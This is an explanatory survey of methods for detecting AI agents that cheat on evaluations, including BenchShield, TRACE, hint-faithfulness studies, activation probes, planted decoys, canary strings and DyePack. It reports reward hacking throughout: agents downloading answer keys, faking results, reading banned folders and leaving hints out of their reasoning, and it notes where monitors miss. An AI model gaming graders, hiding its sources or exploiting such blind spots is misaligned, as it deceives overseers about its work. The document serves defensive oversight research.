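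Short answers are also easy to trace to the wrong source. If the average delivery time were exactly 5 days, a long log would almost certainly contain a 5 somewhere, and a simple text search could match the answer to an unrelated number.

### BenchShield: finding the open routes first

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts from the task instead of the answer. It works out how an agent could cheat, then checks whether a particular run did. It looks for reward hacking, which means getting a better score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task, such as by tampering with the grader or copying answers.

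One of their examples comes from Terminal-Bench 3. A telecoms company's billing records contain several entries for the same customer, and the agent has to group the entries that belong together. The agent's files didn't include the correct groups, but a public code repository did. In one run, the agent wrote a program that grouped the records from the data it had. In another, it found the repository, downloaded the answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs received full reward. The grader checked only the output file containing the finished groups, and nothing in that file recorded how the agent had made them.

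Before a run, BenchShield uses taint analysis to look for such routes. Taint tracking means marking data from a given source and following the mark wherever the data goes. For the billing task, the analysis has four steps:

1. The software lists the task's files, programs and connections, and works out which of them the agent may use. People can add what it can't infer, such as the fact that published copies of the answers are forbidden.
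2. It draws a graph of everything that one part of the system could do to another, such as reading a file or passing data to the grader.
3. It puts a mark on the hidden answers.
4. It follows the mark along every possible step. If the mark can reach the agent, the route is open.

In the billing task, the mark can travel from the public repository through the network to the agent. The software also marks whatever the agent controls, to check whether the agent could change the grader. Across five attempts at each task, this analysis found the complete route in 77% to 100% of known cases, depending on the benchmark.

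During the run, BenchShield records events that could affect the score, such as a hidden file becoming visible to the agent or the agent's work passing to the grader. Some events need interpretation, because a download might be a software manual or an answer key. Several LLM auditors handle these questions, each with only part of the evidence, such as the network activity or the submitted files. They can add labels to the record but can't delete or change the events. The result is one of four verdicts:

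| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the billing task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked | The evidence is complete and passes every check | An honest run, if nobody had published the answers |
| VectorExposed | A forbidden route was open, but nothing shows that the agent took it | The run that grouped the records with its own program |
| AgentViolation | The agent tried or used a forbidden route | The run that downloaded the answers |
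| Inconclusive | Evidence is missing or contradictory | A run with part of its record missing |

VectorExposed and AgentViolation come close to the distinction between exposure and use, except that AgentViolation also covers failed attempts.

A record of events alone would not be enough to catch every substitution. In another task, an agent had to extract mathematics problems and their correct answers from PDF files, run a particular small model on the problems and report the model's output. The agent instead built its results file from the correct answers, without using any of the model's output. It had accessed only files that it was allowed to read or write, so the event record contained nothing forbidden. An auditor found the substitution by reading the submitted files and their edit history.

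### BenchShield's accuracy

Zheng and colleagues tested the verdicts on 60 tasks. They tried to create three kinds of run for each task and succeeded in 144 of the 180 combinations.

| Kind of run | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, no route open | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, route open | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% leaves out the inconclusive runs. BenchShield gave a definite verdict on 126 of the 144 runs and got 121 right, which is 84% of all runs. The 34 runs in the first row were also easy, because they used the task's own reference solution. BenchShield never gave a cheating run the verdict Checked, which would be the most serious mistake for an overseer who relies on it to approve scores. It did accuse three honest runs, and where cheating is rare, mistakes like these could make up a large share of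 its accusations.

Zheng and colleagues compare the 96% with 36% for a language model that read only the task, the transcript and the score. They conclude that a transcript doesn't contain enough information to detect reward hacking reliably. The figures don't quite support this, because the model flagged 35% of the cheating runs and 62.5% of the honest ones. If transcripts contained no useful information, it should have flagged both groups about equally often. It may have applied a different definition of cheating, which clearer instructions could correct. Mohl and colleagues' GPT-5.4 judge did far better with transcripts of other tasks. The 36% and the 96% also come from different samples of runs, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how much the extra records help.

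The cheating runs in the test were replays from a collection of 456 labelled runs. Zheng and colleagues started with more than 31,000 public runs from SkillsBench and ClawsBench, plus runs that Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers had used to check their tasks. They kept runs with a complete set of files, including the agent's actions and the grader's records. The person who contributed each run proposed a label, three others reviewed it independently, and the team resolved any disagreements.

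The researchers found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs, or 69%, but this is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. Terminal-Bench 3 supplied 383 of the runs, while the two much larger collections supplied only 73 between them. The collection also includes runs in which researchers had prompted the agent to cheat.

The collection is more useful for showing how cheating happens. Typically, the agent first tried to cheat about 60% of the way through the run, after doing some legitimate work. A provenance graph of such a run would contain a lot of honest calculation, and an overseer might wrongly assume the answer came from that work.

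The version of BenchShield that Zheng and colleagues tested gets its information about the agent's commands from the agent's tool calls, although it calls this evidence "infrastructure-side". The commands run inside a container, where BenchShield's own recorder can't capture them. The software searches the text of each command for file names and web addresses, and marks commands it can't interpret as unresolved. It doesn't record network connections that a program opens directly at a low level. A system-call log could supply some of the missing information.

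The event check takes less than two minutes and needs no language model, so an evaluator could run it on every submission. With the LLM auditors, a verdict costs about $5 to $10.

### A disputed discovery

Where a result came from can matter even when nobody has accused an agent of breaking a rule. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The company says Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

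Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 written reports. One candidate had a known enzyme, a partner gene next to it and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody knows what the new system does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

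Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research on these systems at the University of Copenhagen, says the pattern wasn't new. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses on a private Claude account, and told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Irish Times, adds that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), the researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022.

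Mestre doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks it more likely that existing scientific knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than Anthropic's description suggests.

Anthropic says its people only wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, and that the agents decided for themselves which candidates looked interesting. The company didn't answer CNN's request for comment.

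Other scientists disagree about how much credit Claude deserves. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and noted that Anthropic's preprint has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks something has really changed, because an agent took a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

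The DNA pattern can't show where the finding came from, because it would look the same whoever found it first and however they found it. Two groups could easily have discovered it independently, since anyone who looks in the right place in the viruses' DNA can find the repeats. Anthropic published a comment in which one agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". That fits an independent discovery, but also a search in which a person had suggested where to look.

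Each explanation would need different evidence. Dated drafts could establish that Mestre had described the pattern before Anthropic's search, but they couldn't show that Claude had used his work. The full prompt and the agents' transcripts would show how much direction people gave during the search. An investigator would need Anthropic's training records to find out whether Claude had learned about the pattern beforehand, because a provenance graph of the 21-hour search wouldn't include what Claude learned in training.

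## Testing whether the reasoning produced the answer

An agent can copy an answer without leaving a trace that a provenance search could find. If the answer is in the prompt, in a file the agent had to read anyway or in the model's memory, copying it takes no extra tool call or connection. The model can then write a plausible solution that ends at the answer it already had. An honest run could produce the same transcript, so the overseer has to test whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer.

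### Hints that models use without mentioning

In AISI's hacking tests, models often left prohibited actions out of their reasoning. Researchers can measure such omissions more precisely by adding a hint to a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Another put it in tags labelled as an answer key, and a third said it came from unauthorised access to the key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, an LLM judge decided whether its chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

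Text hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly linked to model size. Models acknowledged using an unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a hint presented as their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

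Young based this design on Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, that study found much lower acknowledgement rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for R1, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. The rate also depends heavily on how researchers count acknowledgements. For the professor hint, a method that started with a keyword search gave 97.3%, while the judge gave 53.9%. The two can differ because a model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion settled the answer.

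These rates may be too optimistic for covert outsourcing, where the copied answer is usually right. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Anthropic's study also found that when training led a model to exploit hints more, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

An overseer who sees only the final answer learns even less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

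Agents that use tools also leave things out of their reasoning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that 28% of exploits had no explicit rationale in the reasoning. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied models that had learned to trick a test program. Two Qwen models hid or disguised the trick in their reasoning in about 30% of cases, and a Llama and a Gemma model did so in nearly all cases.

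*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful to how a model reached its answer without mentioning a hint the model used. That is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation. But an overseer who has forbidden a source needs to know whether the model used it, even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

### How TRACE works

TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, doesn't depend on the model admitting anything. Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, on the premise that copying an answer takes less work than solving the problem. It has four steps:

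1. Save the model's chain of thought and cut it at several points, such as after 20%, 40% and 60%.
2. At each cut, give the model the original prompt and the reasoning up to that point, and make it answer immediately.
3. Score the early answers. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and took the share that earned the reward. In programming, they took one program and calculated the share of test cases it passed.
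4. Plot the average score against the share of the reasoning that the model had, and calculate the area under the curve.

Suppose an overseer applies this to two correct solutions of a hard counting problem:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Copied answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

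The cuts are 0.2 apart, so the area is:

area = 0.2 × (half the first score + the four middle scores + half the last score)

The honest solution scores 0.2 × (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.38. The copied answer scores 0.2 × (0.4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.98, because the model could usually give the answer before writing any reasoning.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning, when they assume it doesn't cheat. This starting model mostly solves easy problems. TRACE flags a response if the trained model needs less of its reasoning on harder problems than the starting model needed on easy ones.

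The assumption matters because the starting model's average score sets the threshold. If the starting model solved everything honestly and averaged 0.38, TRACE would flag a response that scored 0.6, but if it had copied half its answers, its average would be 0.68 and the same response would pass. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of problems that seem to have no shortcut. An outside evaluator without access to the starting model would need such a set anyway.

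### TRACE compared with reading the reasoning

To test TRACE, Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In mathematics, the correct answer appeared before each question, disguised as a problem number. In programming, the prompt contained a solution and told the model not to use it, or to admit it if it did. Some experiments instead planted faults in the grader, such as accepting any negative number as correct, so they tested grader gaming rather than use of a forbidden source.

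For comparison, a larger model read each response and judged whether it was a genuine solution. This monitor had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming. The researchers compared the methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of cheating that the method catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

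In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use the planted answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. Across their main experiments, Wang and colleagues report gains over the monitor of more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in programming.

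The monitor caught cheating in mathematics mostly by finding logical errors, so it did worse on stronger models, which wrote more convincing solutions. It did better when the model had to work out the answer from the hint. If the hint was "3×3+3" instead of "12", the model tended to do the calculation in its reasoning, where the monitor could detect it.

TRACE did less well in a later study by a team that included one of its authors. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of about 0.6 for TRACE on programming and logic questions. Early in mathematics training, before cheating had become common, TRACE scored at most 0.53. Overseers would most like to catch cheating at that stage, while they can still correct the training.

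These experiments used small models that answered in text. Applying TRACE to an agent would be harder, because the overseer would have to restore the agent's files and programs to their state at each point where the reasoning is cut off before asking for an early answer. The overseer also needs the full chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from a shortened copy, and for many commercial models only the developer has both.

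Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, remove TRACE's need for a way to score answers. They compare each early answer with the model's own final answer, so the method could work on a problem that nobody else has solved. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 50 grade-school mathematics problems, with and without the answer in the prompt. At each point where they cut the reasoning short, they sampled five answers, and they looked for the point where at least four matched the final one. The median point was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the answer in the prompt, and 3% with it.

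Both methods leave the hint in the prompt when they force an early answer. A model that ignored the hint and solved the problem itself might still give the hinted answer when interrupted, and its curve would then look like that of a model that cheated. Shen and colleagues' model solved 40 of the 50 problems without a hint, so it may not have needed one for many of the answers they labelled as hinted. A high score shows that the answer was available and that the model would give it when interrupted, but it is weaker evidence that the model used the hint to reach its final answer.

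### Changing the hint or the problem

An overseer can test whether an answer relied on a suspected source by changing the source and seeing whether the answer changes too. Wang and colleagues labelled their test data this way, counting a response as cheating if the model succeeded with the correct hint but failed when they replaced it with a wrong one.

An overseer could run several tests of this kind on the chessboard task, where the suspected source is a leftover results file containing 14,200:

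| Change | Result | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace 14,200 in the file with 14,300 | The agent submits 14,300 | It copies from the file |
| Replace 14,200 in the file with 14,300 | The agent still submits 14,200 | It can get the answer without the file, by calculation or from memory |
| Forbid queens on three chosen squares | The agent gives the correct new count | It can do the calculation |
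| Forbid queens on three chosen squares | The agent submits 14,200 again | It is repeating a stored answer |
| Ask for an eleven-by-eleven board | The agent gives the correct count | Little, because that number is also published |
| Ask how many solutions begin on each square of the first row | The agent gives twelve correct counts that add up to 14,200 | It can produce the intermediate results of a real search |

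A wrong hint can mislead a model that would have solved the problem without one, so the overseer should also run the task with no hint. If the model succeeds without a hint but fails with a wrong one, it can do the work but follows the hint. If it succeeds only with the correct hint, it probably can't do the work, though it takes a few repeats to rule out bad luck.

A capable model can pass the wrong-hint test even if it copied the answer the first time. Suppose the task is to factor a number and the prompt contains the correct factors. The model can multiply them to check that they are right, then copy them. If the overseer then supplies wrong factors, the model will notice that they don't multiply to the right number, ignore them and factor the number itself. It passes the test because it gives the right answer both times.

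Changing the problem has the same weakness. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the new version may be harder. On the chessboard task, forbidding three squares should require only a small change to a genuine search program, so failure would be fairly strong evidence against the agent. Failure would be much weaker evidence if the change required a different method.

The overseer should ask for intermediate results that the original method would have produced anyway. A search program goes through the first row square by square, so it can easily report the twelve counts. If the agent says it ran such a program but can't supply the counts, its account is doubtful. If it writes a new program to get them, the overseer learns only that the agent could have done the work.

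### When an early answer is honest

Strong models can solve many problems without written reasoning, so the lack of visible effort that TRACE treats as a sign of cheating can have an innocent explanation. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated time horizons for math problems that models had to answer without writing anything first. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 3.5 minutes of human working time, and time horizons had been doubling every nine months. At that pace, they would reach almost nine minutes by the end of 2026. When a problem is shorter than a model's time horizon, having the answer ready at the start of the reasoning often reflects skill.

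Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut short the reasoning of models that had no planted hint. For English problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an area under the curve of 0.75 on grade-school mathematics and 0.18 on AIME, a difficult American competition. The grade-school figure is about twice the honest score in the worked example, so a threshold set on hard problems would flag much honest work on easy ones. Liu and colleagues found that the models had partly memorised the problems, but concluded that memory didn't account for all of the early answers.

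Much larger models show the same pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B answer before they had finished reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, even the earliest answers usually matched the final ones, yet the reasoning continued as if the question were still open. On graduate-level science questions, the early answers started close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Within the DeepSeek family, larger models tended to settle on an answer earlier.

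A model's written reasoning may not have produced its answer, even when the model hasn't cheated. A model that already knows a fact may write several paragraphs before stating it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for questions that a model can answer immediately or guess from a few choices. They also warn that a model may find the answer honestly and then keep checking it, which raises its TRACE score because the answer comes early in a long chain of reasoning.

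An overseer can allow for this by measuring how often the same model gives early answers on new problems of similar difficulty. Suppose copying produces an early answer 95% of the time. An early answer then multiplies the odds that the model copied by 19 if honest runs produce one 5% of the time, but by only about 1.6 if they do so 60% of the time. TRACE is most informative on long, hard problems, where a model has little chance of knowing the answer at the start.

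A related test can give reversed results. Researchers delete one step of the reasoning at a time and measure how much the probability of the final answer changes, taking a larger change as a sign of honest reasoning. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared this measure with human judgements. Among correct answers, honest reasoning averaged 0.230 and after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405, so the honest reasoning appeared to matter less. Their explanation is that a model that can solve the problem can also fill in a missing step.

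When the answers were wrong, none of the automatic measures tested was detectably better than chance at telling unfaithful explanations from honest ones. An LLM judge that read the reasoning did better. Given one honest and one unfaithful explanation, it would rank the unfaithful one as more suspicious about 68% of the time when the answers were wrong and 83% when they were correct.

### Reading the model's internal activity

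An overseer with access to a model's weights can look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of relying on the written reasoning. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. Boppana and colleagues' probes could predict the final answer to a general-knowledge question long before the written reasoning revealed it.

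The same approach can show when an agent decided to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite choice, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The model's reasoning often justified the new decision. An agent may therefore have already decided whether to use a forbidden solver before it writes a paragraph weighing up the choice.

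*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a more direct test for hidden sources. The researchers asked a model for prime numbers too far down the list for it to recall, then supplied the answers as a "top-secret shortcut". The model didn't reveal the hint when asked whether it had used a shortcut, but a decoder, a second model trained to interpret activations, could detect it. The activations came from when the model was reading the user's message, before it had answered, so the decoder might have detected that a hint was present without showing that the model used it.

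*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 133,009 runs in which Qwen3-8B attempted contest programming problems. A detector combining the probes with simple features of the finished files rated a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time, and took eight milliseconds per run. The prompts had invited the model to take shortcuts, which it rarely did otherwise. The detector also worked on runs without the invitation, so it wasn't merely recognising the prompt.

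The shortcuts in these runs included changing the tests and writing expected outputs into the program, both of which leave signs in the finished files. A complete solution recalled from training would leave no such signs, and the probes' training data included no labelled examples of one. *HACKTRACE* therefore strongly supports the claim that activations can reveal known kinds of cheating, but it is weak evidence that they can reveal memorised work.

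Wang and colleagues expect that a model penalised for high TRACE scores would learn to keep its early answers from revealing that it cheated. But when Jiang and colleagues used the probes to penalise cheating during training, the probes stayed accurate, and the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%.

Wang, Pham and colleagues detect cheating using gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. They compress each gradient into a short list of numbers, sort the responses into two groups by these numbers, and have a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each group to decide which one contains the cheating. This method reached an F1 of about 0.8 on programming and logic tasks, compared with 0.6 for TRACE. It became less accurate once more than 90% of responses involved cheating, because the sorting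 method tends to make groups of similar size.

None of these methods was built to separate a recalled answer from a calculated one. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) comes closer. Disabling the parts of a model associated with recall reduced its accuracy on factual questions but not on reasoning puzzles, and disabling the parts associated with reasoning did the opposite. But the experiment had only 60 questions, and a memorised bug fix is much longer than the stored facts it tested. A model may also recall some of a fix and work out the rest.

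Probes can also learn the wrong distinction. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes that told three kinds of reasoning apart with 100% accuracy. But each kind of reasoning came from a different set of questions, so the probes might only have recognised the question set. When the researchers removed information about the question set and format from the activations, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probes had detected only format. That conclusion is too strong, because the question set and the kind of reasoning matched perfectly, so removing information about one would also remove information about the other. The experiment still shows why a probe for copied answers needs honest and copied examples of the same problems in the same format.

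Probes also have to be trained on examples that resemble real cheating. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on explanations from models they had told to pick an answer first and justify it afterwards. These probes failed on explanations that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. Probes trained on cases where a hint changed a model's answer but went unmentioned in its explanation sometimes worked, depending on the model and the source of the examples.

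## Planted answers and check problems

An overseer can also set up tests before the run starts. One is to plant a decoy, a distinctive wrong answer, where only an agent breaking the rules would find it. An agent that submits the decoy has almost certainly copied it. Another is to mix in check problems, whose answers the overseer already knows. An agent that skips or guesses some of the work will probably get some of these wrong.

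On the chessboard task, a decoy could be a leftover results file containing 13,846. The overseer could also set check problems by asking for the counts on 100 boards with different squares blocked, after working out ten of them in advance. Only the check problems catch an agent that invents its counts, because it never opens the results file. Neither test catches an agent that secretly runs the banned solver.

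### The odds of an accidental match

Suppose an honest solver would produce a particular wrong value with probability q. If the overseer plants k decoys and honest mistakes on them are independent, the chance of matching all k is:

chance of an accidental match = qᵏ

If an honest run matches each decoy independently with probability q = 0.01, it matches all k = 3 decoys with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Among 10,000 honest runs, about 100 would match a single decoy, but probably none would match all three.

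If one mistake produces all three wrong values, the chance stays close to 0.01. The overseer should therefore avoid values that an ordinary mistake would produce. On the chessboard task, 1,787 would be a poor decoy, because an honest agent gets that number if it counts rotations and reflections of a solution as the same.

People who copy often match only some of the decoys. The chance of matching at least m of n is then a sum:

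P(at least m matches) = sum from i = m to n of C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i decoys from n. Daily Nous' *Am I the unethical one?* (2023) describes how Garret Merriam, a philosophy professor, used this kind of calculation on a take-home exam. He posted a copy with wrong answers on Quizlet, a study website, and 45 of its questions appeared on the real exam. He suspected anyone who matched at least 19 of the wrong answers, which he calculated would happen by coincidence about 1 time in 100.

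That figure fits a q of about one in four, the rate for a student who gets every question wrong and picks at random among the four wrong options. Most honest students would match far less often. Of 96 students, 40 reached the threshold, and about two-thirds of those confessed. Even if all 96 had been honest, a 1-in-100 threshold would have flagged about one of them, so Merriam was right to keep an open mind about the one borderline student. For the others, he put the odds against coincidence at no less than a billion to one.

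### Random phrases in papers under review

An overseer who picks the decoy at random doesn't have to estimate how often honest people would produce it. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used this approach in 2026 to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did so anyway. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), they drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. They found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

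The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion. The false-alarm rate could be somewhat higher, because a long review may contain several phrases from the list. If an honest review contained ten of them, the chance that it would match both hidden phrases would be about (10/170,000)², or three in a billion. Even if all of the roughly 80,000 reviews contained ten, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 3,600. People also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction.

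Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They chose the markers at random so that reviewers whose natural style resembles a model's would face no extra risk. In their experiments, an invented citation appeared in 98.6% of model-written reviews on average, and over 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after another model paraphrased them.

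Hidden text catches careless people, but the ICML organisers acknowledge that a reviewer who knows about it can remove it. It also works less well on AI agents, because an agent reads the hidden instruction just as another model would, while a human reviewer doesn't see it. Finding the planted phrase in an agent's answer therefore can't show whether the agent or another model wrote it.

### Planted files in tests of agents

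In several recent tests, researchers plant the correct answer and record whether the agent opens it. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid solution files in simple games such as Wordle. Of the twelve models tested, three read the hidden solution in 0% of sessions, while Grok 4.1 Fast read it most often, in 56.3%. In ten-game Wordle sessions, models that had read the file once almost always did so again.

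*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the same method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task's `admin/` folder holds the planted solution and the grader's tests, and a file monitor records every access. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed either.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning against unintended shortcuts | Told not to read `admin/` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
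| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Gemini's increase under the vague warning may be due to chance, because each group had fewer than 90 runs. Its rate under the explicit ban is harder to dismiss.

In the "no warning" runs, the folder's README described the solutions and tests but didn't forbid agents to read them, so the rates from these runs don't measure covert outsourcing. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it.

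The file monitor raises an alarm only when something opens a planted file, so it can't detect answers from anywhere else. The measured rates are therefore lower bounds on cheating in these environments. Opening a file doesn't prove copying, but planting a distinctive wrong value in it would give stronger evidence if the agent submitted that value.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a check closer to a true decoy, in which the overseer adds a case whose stored answer no honest analysis could produce. A perfect score on the whole test then triggers an investigation. This takes little effort and works however the agent got the answers. But an agent that copied most of the answers and got one ordinary case wrong would avoid the alarm, so the overseer should investigate any pass on the impossible case, whatever the total score.

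*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting random values in every source that an agent might read to cheat. BrowseComp's published answer key, for example, could include a few. The paper doesn't test this, but the approach is promising in theory because a long random value has a tiny q.

### Canary strings

The same idea was used earlier to detect training contamination. Publishers put canary strings, which are unique pieces of text and usually long random identifiers, in a benchmark's files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that every BIG-bench task includes one. These strings failed to keep BIG-bench out of GPT-4's training data, but a model that can complete a canary string from its first few characters has almost certainly seen it in training.

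A model that can reproduce a benchmark's canary string may not have seen the questions, because it could have learned the string from a web page that discusses the benchmark. The reverse problem is more serious. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have learned the answers, because someone may have reposted the questions without the string, or a developer may have deleted the string and kept the questions. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries don't work against a developer who wants to train on the test.

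### DyePack

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, put the marker into the questions and answers themselves, so that a model that learns the test also learns the marker. The name refers to the packs of dye that banks hide among banknotes. The method has four steps:

1. Choose several trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and add each to a different group of questions.
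2. Pick an answer letter at random for each phrase, and list it as the correct answer to every question in that group.
3. Publish these questions mixed in with the ordinary ones.
4. Ask a model the marked questions later, and count the phrases for which its most common answer is the chosen letter.

Because the target letters are random, a model that has never seen the test matches each phrase with probability 1/10 when there are ten answer options, even if it always picks the same letter when unsure. The binomial sum from the exam example therefore gives an exact false-positive rate. For seven or more matches out of eight, the rate is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about seven in ten million.

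Cheng and colleagues tested five models of about seven or eight billion parameters, before and after training them on marked tests. On two multiple-choice benchmarks with eight phrases, every trained model matched at least seven and no untrained model matched more than one. The method was weaker on open-ended questions, where the marker was an opening sentence instead of a letter. On these, Llama-2 matched only four of eight phrases after training, which an untrained model would do about 0.5% of the time.

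In these experiments the models trained on the test set alone, and the signal might be weaker when the test is a tiny part of a huge training set. The guarantee limits false accusations, but the method may still miss some contaminated models. A developer who recognises the trigger phrases can also delete the questions that contain them.

DyePack was designed to detect training on published answers, but an agent that downloads those answers during a run would also copy the false ones planted among them. If the agent had web access, the overseer couldn't tell from a match alone whether the model had been trained on the answers or the agent had downloaded them.

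### Watermarked questions

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) marks only the wording of the questions, because false answers make a test less useful. A language model rephrases each question. At every step, a secret key and the preceding two tokens determine a random "green" half of the vocabulary, and software makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. The rephrased questions contain more green tokens than chance would produce, but a reader without the key wouldn't notice.

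To test a suspect model, the overseer feeds it the questions and records the token to which it assigns the highest probability at each point. The model should choose green tokens about half the time if it has never trained on the marked text, and more often if it has learned the questions' wording. The overseer counts each combination of context and prediction only once, so that repeated phrases don't distort the result, and then calculates the chance of getting at least that many green tokens from fair coin tosses.

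Even a small preference becomes convincing over a long test. In one experiment, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, roughly 1,400 more than half. The standard deviation for that many fair coin tosses is only 108.

Sander and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens, adding the marked tests a set number of times. With four copies of the tests, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose by 4.3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.001. On the smaller ARC-Challenge set, accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but the p-value was only about 0.06. Models trained without the tests had unremarkable p-values, as expected.

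The p-value is the probability that an uncontaminated model would score at least as high as the tested model. An overseer who tests 1,000 clean models should therefore expect about one p-value of 0.001 or lower. The paper mistakenly describes the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated.

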